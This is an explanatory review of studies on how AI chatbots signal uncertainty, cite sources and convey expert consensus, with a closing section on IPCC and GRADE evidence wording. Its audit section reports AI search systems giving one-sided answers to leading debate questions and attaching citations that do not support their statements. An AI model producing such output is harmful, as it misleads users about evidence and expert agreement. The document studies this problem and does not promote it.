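A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tried colouring individual figures to show doubt. They asked people to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In their first experiment, with 90 people, the AI search tool tended to give a wrong cargo figure for the last comparison. On that comparison, 47% of people using the tool chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine. Yet the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

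In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI search tool. One group saw no highlighting. For a second group, the tool marked a figure in red if its token probability was 50% or less. For a third, it also marked the other figures in green. On the last comparison, 26% of people chose the right car without highlighting, 53% with red only, and 58% with red and green.

Highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people in the highlighted groups who first asked for the whole comparison at once, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question in the second task, and 15 of 31 did in the third, which contained the errors. Measuring only reported trust would have missed most of this benefit, because average reliability ratings did not differ significantly: they were 4.1 out of 5 without highlighting, 3.8 with red only and 4.0 with both colours.

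Conditions for a warning were close to ideal. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task, so the red marks usually fell on mistakes, and anyone who asked again could get the right figures. Even so, more than 40% of people shown the highlighting chose the wrong car.

Highlighting did less well on medical questions. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight questions with AI answers, half of them wrong, and let them search the web. Apart from a group with no display, participants saw one of three:

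- a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the argument with a score for each step
- red shading on each word according to its token probability

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did fewer internet searches and checked fewer links, apparently relying on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

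The three displays differed in both how they estimated confidence and how much detail they showed, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Shading every word may have helped less than colouring the car measurements because of what a low token probability means in each case. On a cargo figure, it raises doubt about a fact that decides the question, while in ordinary prose it may only mean that the model could have used another word. Highlighting can also put people off good answers, since Li and Aral found in a large experiment on AI search that it lowered trust whether it signalled high or low confidence.

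### Six displays compared

The largest of these experiments, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), measured only what people reported. In June 2025, 5,151 US adults who regularly used generative AI each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the chatbot's answer was either right or wrong.

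Participants saw one of six versions of the screenshot. One had no display, and another had only source icons. Three showed high or low confidence, one with a label, one with a label in a separate chat bubble, and one with a percentage (85% or 30%). The last combined source icons with wording about agreement, such as "Plant experts agree".

People shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. The gap is about a sixth of the typical spread in ratings. This comparison does not show how much either display changed ratings compared with showing no confidence level.

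Whether the answer was right made almost exactly the same difference (3.77 against 3.62), even though the researchers had assigned the confidence levels without regard to accuracy. The type of display also made little difference. People reported the most trust with the plain label and the least with the percentage, but the gap was about an eighth of the typical spread.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again about their trust and overall impression. The differences between types of display were no longer significant. Trust now depended mainly on whether the answer had been right, with a gap between right and wrong answers of about 1.9 times the typical spread in ratings. Displays could still be useful when someone is deciding whether to take a chatbot's advice, because nobody has told them whether it is right.

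Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence displays and by 0.41 points after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to err towards low confidence, since people react badly to confident mistakes. That might protect a chatbot's reputation, but understating confidence can also make people reject good answers. The experiment could not measure that effect because participants did not have to act on the answers.

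### What the consensus wording can show

The sixth display is the closest these experiments came to testing a consensus cue. The table gives the wording for each question.

| Question | High-confidence wording | Low-confidence wording |
|---|---|---|
| Snake plant | "Plant experts agree on the best care" | "Not many sources list these same instructions" |
| Acceleration | "according to this accepted approach" | "There may be disagreement in the math world" |
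| Drug dose | "The widely accepted oral dosage" | "not all the sources I checked agree" |

The experiment can show whether consensus wording makes an answer seem more or less accurate. The gap between high and low confidence did not differ significantly among the four displays that had a confidence level, so people may have treated the consensus wording much like any other confidence label. People who saw the consensus wording also rated the information as more sufficient for judging the answer than people who saw the chat bubble did (3.50 against 3.34). The source icons could account for that difference, because everyone who saw the consensus wording also saw the icons.

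But all three questions were settled. For example, physicists agree that a 2 kg block pushed with 4 newtons on a frictionless surface accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. The low-confidence wording therefore created false balance. The high-confidence wording could be just as misleading, since some participants read that plant experts agreed on watering a snake plant every day, which is wrong.

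People's reactions to these statements cannot show how they would respond to an accurate account of a real dispute. The researchers also asked participants how accurate the answer was, but not how much experts agreed on it. Someone could rate the block answer as less accurate because the chatbot seemed unreliable, without believing that physicists disagreed. And an experiment on a real dispute, such as whether to start mammograms at 40, could not end by telling participants the correct answer.

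### What people think "confidence" means

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for confidence displays. All eight said it would help to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. The table shows what "85% confident" would mean under each reading.

| Reading of "confidence" | What "85% confident" would mean | What a user might do |
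|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | Of many such answers, 85% are right | Check if a mistake would be serious |
| Share of the answer that is accurate | About 15% of this answer is wrong | Look for the wrong part |
| Faithfulness to the source | 85% of the answer comes from the source | Check whether the source is good |
| Agreement among sources | Most sources give this answer | Treat the question as largely settled |
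| Checking already done | The system has verified the answer | Skip checking |

Only the first reading matches the usual meaning of calibration. Several people switched between readings within one interview. One said of a very confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified", and concluded that there was no need to check it again. Interviews with eight young people cannot establish how common each reading is, but they do show that a well-calibrated figure can still mislead, as when a user takes 85% as agreement among sources and draws a conclusion about experts that the figure does not support.

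Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly and found that 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice. Yet asking the chatbot to rate its confidence was one of the least common ways respondents checked answers. More often, they searched online or looked at the sources.

### What "very likely" means to people and to models

Words avoid the false precision of a percentage, but readers attach different numbers to them. "Possible" is the clearest case. In human studies, people put it at about 37% on average, but their answers cluster near 0% and near 50%, so few are close to the average. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign numbers to "possible" and ten other expressions.

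The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and mostly gave similar numbers. The largest difference was on "possible", which the models put at 51% on average. They also tended to give somewhat higher numbers than people did for words such as "unlikely".

AI models may still not use phrases such as "very likely" the way people understand them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, prompted GPT-4o to include such phrases in its answers to science questions. They then found the number for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right. For comparison, they averaged the numbers people had assigned to the same phrases in earlier psychological studies.

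| Phrase | Average human reading | Number that best fits GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Confident | 90% | 84% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85% would trust those answers far too much. Answers with "I think", which sounds weaker, were more accurate. But the last column shows only how accurate the answers with each phrase were on one set of questions, not how GPT-4o would define the phrases. Some of the numbers may also be based on very few answers, so the 0% for "likely" should not be taken literally.

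The two studies are compatible, because a model can put "very likely" at 85% when asked and still attach it to answers that are usually wrong. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a model's hedges shifts from one set of questions to another, which is another reason not to expect a single table for converting phrases to percentages to work everywhere. Even human averages can look odd, with "almost certain" and "absolutely certain" both at 92% in the list that Duan and colleagues compiled.

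### Numbers, labels or words?

A clear advantage of numbers is that researchers can check them against how often the answers were right. Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed exact, though some found them vague without an explanation of where they came from. A phrase such as "about 70% likely to be right" would rule out several misreadings seen in the interviews, but it would need testing with users.

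Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which confidence scores brought people's trust more in line with the AI's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate. People could not tell which answers were wrong among those with the same score.

Labels such as "high confidence" are quick to read, but they don't show the threshold the developer chose, which could be 60% on one system and 95% on another. Labels suit cases where a user has only two options, such as acting now or checking first, and where the threshold reflects how harmful a mistake would be. The slightly higher trust people reported for labels is not a reason to prefer them, because those labels were unrelated to accuracy.

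Hedges fit naturally into conversation, and a system can attach one to a particular claim. Among the verbal displays, they also have the best evidence of changing behaviour, which comes from the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But readers interpret them differently, and a small change of wording can make the doubt seem to come from the AI rather than the evidence. None of the experiments compared numbers, labels and hedges with equally accurate confidence and a real decision to make, so we cannot tell from them which is best.

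None of the three tells a user whether experts agree, so an answer to a contested question needs a separate statement about that.

### The cost of hedging

In a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson, which Warren and colleagues summarise, highlighting uncertain parts of an AI's output reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. Hedges can also slow people down. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people in the impersonal group spent 2.2 minutes on questions with a hedged answer and 1.8 minutes on the others.

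*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that hedging made people much less likely to accept what an AI said when it was correct. The AI, working with people on a collaborative task, hedged when its internal uncertainty was high, and 69% of its hedges came on turns where it was wrong. On those turns, hedging reduced acceptance from 57% to 41%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the AI hedged but was correct, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%.

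That works out to about 11 fewer wrong turns and 12 fewer right turns accepted per 100 hedges. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, even though more than two-thirds of the hedges were on errors. These are rough estimates from small numbers of turns, but they show that placing warnings mostly on errors is not enough.

The results for impersonal hedges from Kim and colleagues can be used to work out how accurate a display has to be. When the AI was right, 95% of people's final answers were right without a hedge and 83% with one, a loss of 11.7 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, 33% were right without a hedge and 48% with one, a gain of 15.2 points. If p is the share of hedges that fall on wrong answers, the average gain per hedge is

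p × 15.2 − (1 − p) × 11.7

This is above zero when p is greater than 11.7 ÷ (15.2 + 11.7), so hedging helps only if more than about 43% of the hedged answers are wrong.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Without hedges, a user who behaved like these participants would end up with about 82 right answers. The table shows how placing hedges in different ways would change that number.

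| How the system places its hedges | Wrong answers hedged (of 20) | Right answers hedged (of 80) | Share of hedges on wrong answers | Change in the user's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, on a quarter of answers | 5 | 20 | 20% | −1.6 |
| As models do unprompted | 4.9 | 8.9 | 36% | −0.3 |
| With a fairly accurate signal | 12 | 8 | 60% | +0.9 |
| On every wrong answer and no others | 20 | 0 | 100% | +3.0 |

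The second row uses figures from *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), which found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked to. These hedges are a weak signal of error, with an AUROC of 0.56. The study's questions were so hard that 64% of hedged answers were wrong, so the same hedges would probably have helped there. On easier questions, more of the hedges fall on right answers, and they do slight harm. A developer who tests hedges only on hard questions could overestimate their value in ordinary use.

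Even perfectly placed hedges add only three right answers in this example, because people who saw a hedge on a wrong answer still got the question wrong about half the time. A warning with a better source might do more. People might also respond more strongly once they learned that a system's warnings were reliable, but a session of eight questions with random hedges could not test this.

The calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. If accepting a wrong answer did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, hedging would be worthwhile once about 20% of the hedged answers were wrong. That lower threshold might suit a question about a drug dose, where a mistake could be dangerous and checking with a pharmacist is easy. But hedging more is not always safer, because an unnecessary hedge could lead a 60-year-old woman to put off a mammogram.

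## Do citations help people judge an answer, or only make them trust it more?

A hedge can make people doubt an answer without giving them a better one, but a citation can at least show them where to look. If a chatbot tells a 42-year-old woman to start having mammograms and links to the USPSTF's recommendation, she can open the page, confirm that the panel recommends it, and read how certain the panel is.

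The same link can also make the answer seem more credible to readers who never open it, because people tend to assume that a writer who names sources has evidence. The source icons in Warren and colleagues' experiment could have only this effect, because participants saw a screenshot and couldn't open the sources.

### Do links raise trust when nobody checks them?

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations linked to relevant pages that a search engine found after GPT-4 had written the answer, so the answer was not based on them. Other participants got random links from earlier participants' questions.

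Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between none and one was about a sixth of the typical spread in ratings, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. The analysis treated about 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten, so the results are less certain than they look.

Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for that is weak. After adjustment for age, education and similar factors, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving about 0.13. The researchers did not report testing whether this remaining gain was significant. They found no significant difference in trust between answers without citations (7.73) and answers whose random citations people had checked (7.55).

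A "check" in this study meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. People did this for 10% of the answers that had citations, and they trusted those answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, but people who already doubted an answer also had more reason to check it. Seeing the address of an unrelated page did not make people trust the chatbot's next answers less. Since nobody marked the answers as right or wrong, the study can't show whether citations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

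In a much larger study, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) first estimated how often people are likely to see AI answers by running 11,372 real queries through Google in each of seven countries in late 2024. AI answers appeared for 51% of health queries and 56% of general knowledge queries, but only 5% of shopping queries. They appeared for 49% of queries phrased as questions.

Li and Aral ran a preregistered experiment (they published the plan in advance) with 4,927 US adults, broadly representative by age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read answers from Google's AI search to nine queries, such as whether more gun control would reduce crime and how often adults need vaccines. Six groups of about 800 people saw the same text with different features around it. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers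 averaged the five ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

| Change to the AI answer | Effect on trust | Effect on willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Replacing one good link with a bad one | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Adding uncertainty highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Highlighting only doubtful statements, instead of both doubtful and well-supported ones | −0.34 | −0.49 |
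| Reporting that few users found such answers helpful, instead of most | −0.21 | −0.29 |

Links raised trust only slightly, by less than a tenth of the typical spread in ratings. The stated share of users who had found such answers helpful had a larger effect, although the researchers had picked that number at random. Links raised trust significantly on only three of the nine topics: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation. They raised trust in the inflation answer even though it was partly wrong. Google's answer about how governments fight inflation included measures against deflation, such as higher public spending, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

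Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid. However, they replaced only one link in an answer, either with a broken link or with a link to an irrelevant page, and a reader would normally have to open that link to discover the problem. The experiment counted every click on the page, including clicks on the rating scales, so it didn't measure how many people opened the link. The result therefore suggests that bad links mostly go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that people keep trusting an answer after they find one.

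Li and Aral report that highlighting lowered trust whether it showed high or low confidence, but this result also needs a narrower reading because no group saw high confidence alone. One version of an answer had green and orange highlighting, and the other had only orange. Trust was 0.34 points lower for the orange-only version. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, almost all of the average fall of 0.16 points came from the orange-only version, and the two colours together made hardly any difference.

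Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and that orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. Neither colour represented the model's internal confidence, but orange was a crude cue about consensus. People may be right to trust an answer less when they see orange on a disputed question such as tax policy. But highlighting also lowered trust in the answer about the harmful effects of climate change, where experts largely agree.

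### Do sources lead to better decisions?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in favour of citations. It measured what people did with an answer as well as how they rated it. The researchers gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, with or without an explanation and with or without three links. Half of the answers were correct.

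The last column of the table is a calculation of how often people would be right if they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 80% of the time.

| What the AI gave | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Right overall | Right overall with a better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 45% | 58% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% | 66% |
| Answer and links | 73% | 68% | 53% | 65% |
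| Answer, explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 52% | 69% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links without an explanation made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as a useful aid should. Most AI systems explain their answers by default, so comparing the second and fourth rows comes closest to ordinary use. In that comparison, links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 83% to 77% and barely changed agreement with right ones.

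Links also made people surer of their final answers, even when the AI was wrong. On questions the AI got wrong without giving an explanation, links raised people's confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. Links still reduced overreliance, so measuring only confidence would have wrongly suggested that they mislead people.

People who opened a link did better than people who didn't. When the AI was wrong, they got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open any and 20% for people who had no links. When the AI was right, the figures were 82%, 75% and 73%. As with Liao and Sundar's optional verification button, the people who clicked may have differed from the others, so reading the sources may not explain the whole gap. But Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers had links, so the overall benefit of providing them does not depend on who clicked.

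When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time. Some may have glanced at the page without finding the relevant passage. People who opened links spent 2.1 minutes on each question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who didn't.

The links in this experiment were unusually good. All were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate even when the AI's answer was wrong, so a careful reader could often catch the mistake. Forty-five participants commented that they had gone against the AI when a source contradicted it. Links to pages that repeated the AI's mistake would probably have made overreliance worse.

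In another 29 comments, participants described rejecting answers for having no links. This checks only whether sources are present, so a system could pass with bad ones. But people without links had little else to go on. One participant wrote, "Without being able to verify info, my gut was my best answer."

An explanation can also contain signs that the answer is wrong. In the Brazil example, the AI answered yes, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes Brazil's share slightly less than half. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves in a similar way. People agreed with those 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong explanations that were consistent. Because there were only three such examples, other differences between the questions could explain some of the gap.

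A hedge might persuade more people to open an answer's sources. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a 2025 pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, gave six people quiz answers with a button for viewing the source. Participants pressed it for 70% of the answers that opened with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. After looking, they adopted 58% of the answers with matching sources and 16% of those with unrelated ones.

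The study had only six participants, so its result can only suggest what a larger study should test. The paper's totals also imply that people who did not look at the sources adopted far more of the answers with unrelated sources than of those with matching ones, even though the sources were hidden behind a button and these people could not see the difference. Chance or an error in the figures seems the most likely explanation.

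Even if the pattern is real, an answer with a bad citation can still be correct. Sohn and colleagues made half the answers correct both when the source matched and when it didn't, so someone who rejected every answer with an unrelated source would have rejected right answers along with wrong ones.

### How often do people open sources?

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and participants opened one for only 26% of the answers that included links. In the team's smaller study, where 16 people thought aloud to a researcher while using ChatGPT, the rate was 64%. People may check more when someone is watching, so laboratory sessions could overstate how often they check at home.

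Checking also depends on whether people like the answer. In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) watched 21 people with technical expertise use Google and one AI search tool (Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat). Participants opened about one source per question with the AI tools and almost four with Google. This comparison exaggerates how much more carefully they checked with Google, because Google mainly returned links while the AI tools gave a written answer.

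It is fairer to compare two kinds of question that participants put to the AI tools. The researchers asked participants for their opinions on public debates, then gave them leading questions that either fitted or opposed those opinions. For example, someone in favour of zoos might ask "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?" Participants opened an average of 1.7 sources when the question opposed their view and 0.5 when it fitted, so they checked less when a one-sided answer would have confirmed what they already believed.

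Survey figures on how often people click the links in AI answers vary widely because the surveys ask different people different questions. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Reuters Institute, 2025), which covers six countries, found that 33% of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and 37% said they sometimes did. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in the United Kingdom say they click through, based on an Ipsos survey for a publishers' association.

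The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports a much lower figure. In a survey of 27 markets, only 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% figure understates how often users click because the respondents include people who may not use chatbots for news.

### Do the cited pages support the answer?

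A reader who opens a citation may find that the page doesn't support the claim. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same team, audited this problem. In August 2025, the researchers put 303 questions to nine AI systems. Some were search tools, and others were "deep research" systems, which run many searches and write a long report. The researchers split each answer into statements and used GPT-5 to judge which of the listed pages supported each one.

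Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations that link to a page supporting the attached statement. If four of seven citations do, the score is 4/7, or 57%. A separate measure is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed pages supports. If one of six relevant statements has no support, the score is 1/6, or 17%.

| System | Citation accuracy | Statements with no support | One-sided answers on debates |
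|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

These figures are rough. GPT-5's judgements about support correlated only moderately (0.62) with human ones on a sample of 100. The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points below the figure in its results table. It is also hard to see how 58% of Perplexity's citations could lead to supporting pages while 97.5% of its relevant statements had no support, unless most of the good citations were attached to statements that didn't address the question. Developers have since released newer models, which may cite more accurately.

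The last column covers 168 questions about public debates. Venkit and colleagues counted an answer as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for each side, which is a lenient test of balance. But the questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and a system that simply answers such a question will tend to give one side.

GPT-5 deep research had the most accurate citations of the six but still gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. A developer could therefore fix every faulty citation and still leave users with a misleading picture of the debate.

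### Five accurate citations and a false impression

Participants in the study of AI search tools noticed that answers could be one-sided even when the sources were not. One said that the cited pages "actually spoke about all the negatives and positives", while the answer just conformed to the question. Of the 21 participants, 19 objected to this selective use of sources. Twelve found that citations with different numbers led to the same or very similar content, so five citations may represent fewer than five independent sources.

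A reader who opens the pages can discover either problem. Evidence that the answer leaves out is harder to notice. Suppose 40 equally good trials have tested whether a supplement improves memory in older people. Twenty found a benefit and 20 found none, and researchers disagree about why. A user asks why the supplement helps memory. The AI system explains how it might work and cites five of the trials.

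All five papers are real and found a benefit. Each supports the statement it is cited for, so citation accuracy is 100%, and every statement is supported. A user who reads all five papers will find no mistake and may well conclude that the research favours the supplement.

Whether that conclusion is reasonable depends on how the system chose the papers. The table gives the chance that all five cited trials would be favourable, both for the evenly divided research and for a case in which 36 of the 40 trials found a benefit.

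| How the system picks five trials | If 20 of 40 found a benefit | If 36 of 40 found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.4% | 57% |
| By searching for support | 100% | 100% |

A user who sees five favourable trials cited can't tell from the list whether the system picked them at random or looked for papers that supported its answer. If it picked at random, getting five favourable trials would be about 24 times as likely when the trials nearly all agreed as when they were evenly split, so the citations would be good evidence of agreement. If it looked for supporting papers, it would find five in both cases, and the citations would not show how far the trials agree.

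None of these experiments asked people what they thought experts believed, so we don't know how many would draw the false conclusion. Ding and colleagues suggest that people treat citations as a form of endorsement. But five citations hardly raised trust more than one did, and we would expect a noticeable difference if people counted citations like votes. Still, people could think that five citations show wider agreement than one without trusting the answer more.

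To correct the impression, the system has to add information about the research as a whole. The table shows three ways to do this for the supplement.

| What to add | What the answer could say | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The range of the literature | "Of 40 trials, 20 found a benefit and 20 did not" | With trials of unequal quality, a simple count gives a small, weak trial the same weight as a large, careful one |
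| Review-level evidence | "A systematic review of all 40 trials found the results too mixed to recommend it" | The review may be out of date, or another review may disagree |
| The strongest dissent | "The longest trial found no benefit after two years" | On a settled question, it could create false balance |

A systematic review is often the best single source to add, because reviewers search for all the relevant studies by a stated method and assess their quality. A user can learn more about the state of the evidence from a citation to one good review than from citations to five individual trials. But reviewers can interpret the same evidence differently, as the breast screening panels did, and then the user also needs to hear the main opposing view.

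Four more links to groups that recommend starting at 40 would make the USPSTF's advice look better supported to the 42-year-old woman, but she still wouldn't learn that experts disagree. A link to the ACP's guidance, with a sentence on how it differs, would show her that she has a decision to make.

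## How can an answer show where a debate stands?

To describe a debate fairly, an answer has to convey how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. Climate scientists and medical guideline panels have written rules for describing evidence, and researchers have tested some of the wording on the public. AI developers have tried other formats, including meters that count papers and pairs of systems that argue opposite sides.

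### Evidence and agreement in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, assesses climate research for governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out its rules for describing uncertainty. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement separately, as low, medium or high, and use the two ratings to determine what they report.

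| Ratings | What the authors report |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A confidence level or a probability |
| Robust evidence or high agreement, but not both | A confidence level or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
| Limited evidence and low agreement | The two ratings only |

Confidence is a judgement, not a probability, and runs from very low to very high. Authors express probabilities with a separate set of likelihood terms. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, "very likely" 90% to 100% and "virtually certain" 99% to 100%. "Unlikely" means 0% to 33%, "very unlikely" 0% to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0% to 1%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%, and authors must not use it to mean that they don't know.

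A single sentence can include both a likelihood term and a confidence level. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, cite an example in which the IPCC called the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents this century "very unlikely", with "high confidence". The likelihood term puts the chance of a collapse at 10% or less, and the confidence level describes the grounds for that estimate.

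A single confidence level can hide a dispute, because "medium confidence" could describe good evidence that experts argue about or thin evidence that they all accept. In a survey by Kause and colleagues, IPCC authors' confidence rose more with the strength of the evidence than with the level of agreement. When the evidence was robust but agreement was low, 14% declined to give a confidence level, compared with 3% when both were high. Someone who wants to know whether experts agree would learn more from separate ratings of evidence and agreement.

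Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups of experts tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that authors write down their own judgements before the discussion starts. The simulated medical panels described earlier had the same weakness.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE, a system for writing medical guidelines, separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. *GRADE guidelines* (Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues, 2013) describes how a panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, then makes a strong or conditional recommendation. The panel also considers the balance of benefits and harms, how much patients differ in what they value, and sometimes the cost.

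Weak evidence normally leads to conditional advice, a rule that Guyatt (2025) repeats in *Core GRADE 7*, but Andrews and colleagues describe five kinds of exception. For example, there is only weak evidence that whole-body scans for cancer do any good, but they certainly cause false alarms and use scarce resources, so a panel can strongly advise against them. Weak evidence also suggests that the more toxic of two drugs for a life-threatening fungal infection prevents more deaths. Nearly every patient would accept the added toxicity for a possibly better chance of survival, so a panel can strongly recommend that drug. An AI system that turned "strong recommendation" into "strong evidence" would mislead users in both cases.

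Strong advice based on weak evidence is common. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (2023) found that 96 of 151 strong recommendations in one set of national guidelines were supported only by low- or very low-certainty evidence, or by no studies.

Agreement among experts does not guarantee good evidence. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, studied American heart and cancer guidelines that label each recommendation as based on evidence or expert consensus. Among the heart recommendations with low-quality evidence, 58% of the consensus-based ones were strong, compared with 38% of the evidence-based ones. Only 4 of the 115 strong consensus-based recommendations fitted any of the exceptions under which GRADE, a system for rating evidence and recommendations, allows a strong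 recommendation despite low-quality evidence. Some of the other 111 were hardly controversial, such as calculating a patient's individual risk before a heart valve procedure. The gap was smaller in the cancer guidelines, where 32% of the consensus-based recommendations with low-quality evidence were strong, compared with 27% of the evidence-based ones.

Hormone therapy shows the harm that overly firm advice can do. In the 1990s, weak evidence suggested that taking it after the menopause protected women's hearts but raised their risk of breast cancer. Many family doctors read the guidelines of the time as strongly recommending it and encouraged patients to use it. Randomised trials later disproved the heart benefit, at least for women well past the menopause, and confirmed the cancer risk. Andrews and colleagues argue that the advice should have been conditional, because cautious women would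 have had good reason to decline.

Panels can also accept the same figures and still disagree. According to Andrews and colleagues, giving beta-blockers around the time of surgery prevents about 15 heart attacks per 1,000 patients at moderate risk but causes about 5 strokes. The drugs are therefore worth taking only for someone who considers a stroke less than three times as bad as a heart attack. An AI answer could give both figures and explain how the choice depends on them. It would also need to include other panels' advice, because a GRADE rating comes from one panel and doesn't show whether others disagree.

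### What readers make of the terms

Every IPCC report includes a table that defines its likelihood terms, but readers still misinterpret them. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors intended. In every sample, their estimates were much closer to 50% than the intended probabilities were.

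One group could refer to the IPCC's table, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group gave estimates closer to the intended ranges and distinguished better between the terms. For the most extreme terms, putting the numbers in the sentence doubled the share of correct readings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Climate Predictions are Better Understood by Adding Numerical Estimates To Verbal Communications* (2014). But even in that group, fewer than half of the estimates for any term were within the IPCC's range.

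Budescu also proposes redefining the terms to match ordinary usage. Definitions based on American answers matched about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own definitions. AI developers could follow both suggestions by using probability words as most people understand them and putting the number beside each one. A key on a separate help page probably wouldn't help much, since the IPCC's table didn't prevent the misreadings.

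The wording of a probability can also change how much people think experts agree. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people, comparing "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small possibility". In one experiment, participants understood the two phrases to mean similar probabilities, about 24% and 19%. Yet when a scientist in an imagined discussion called a temperature rise "unlikely", 48% of participants thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist used "a small possibility".

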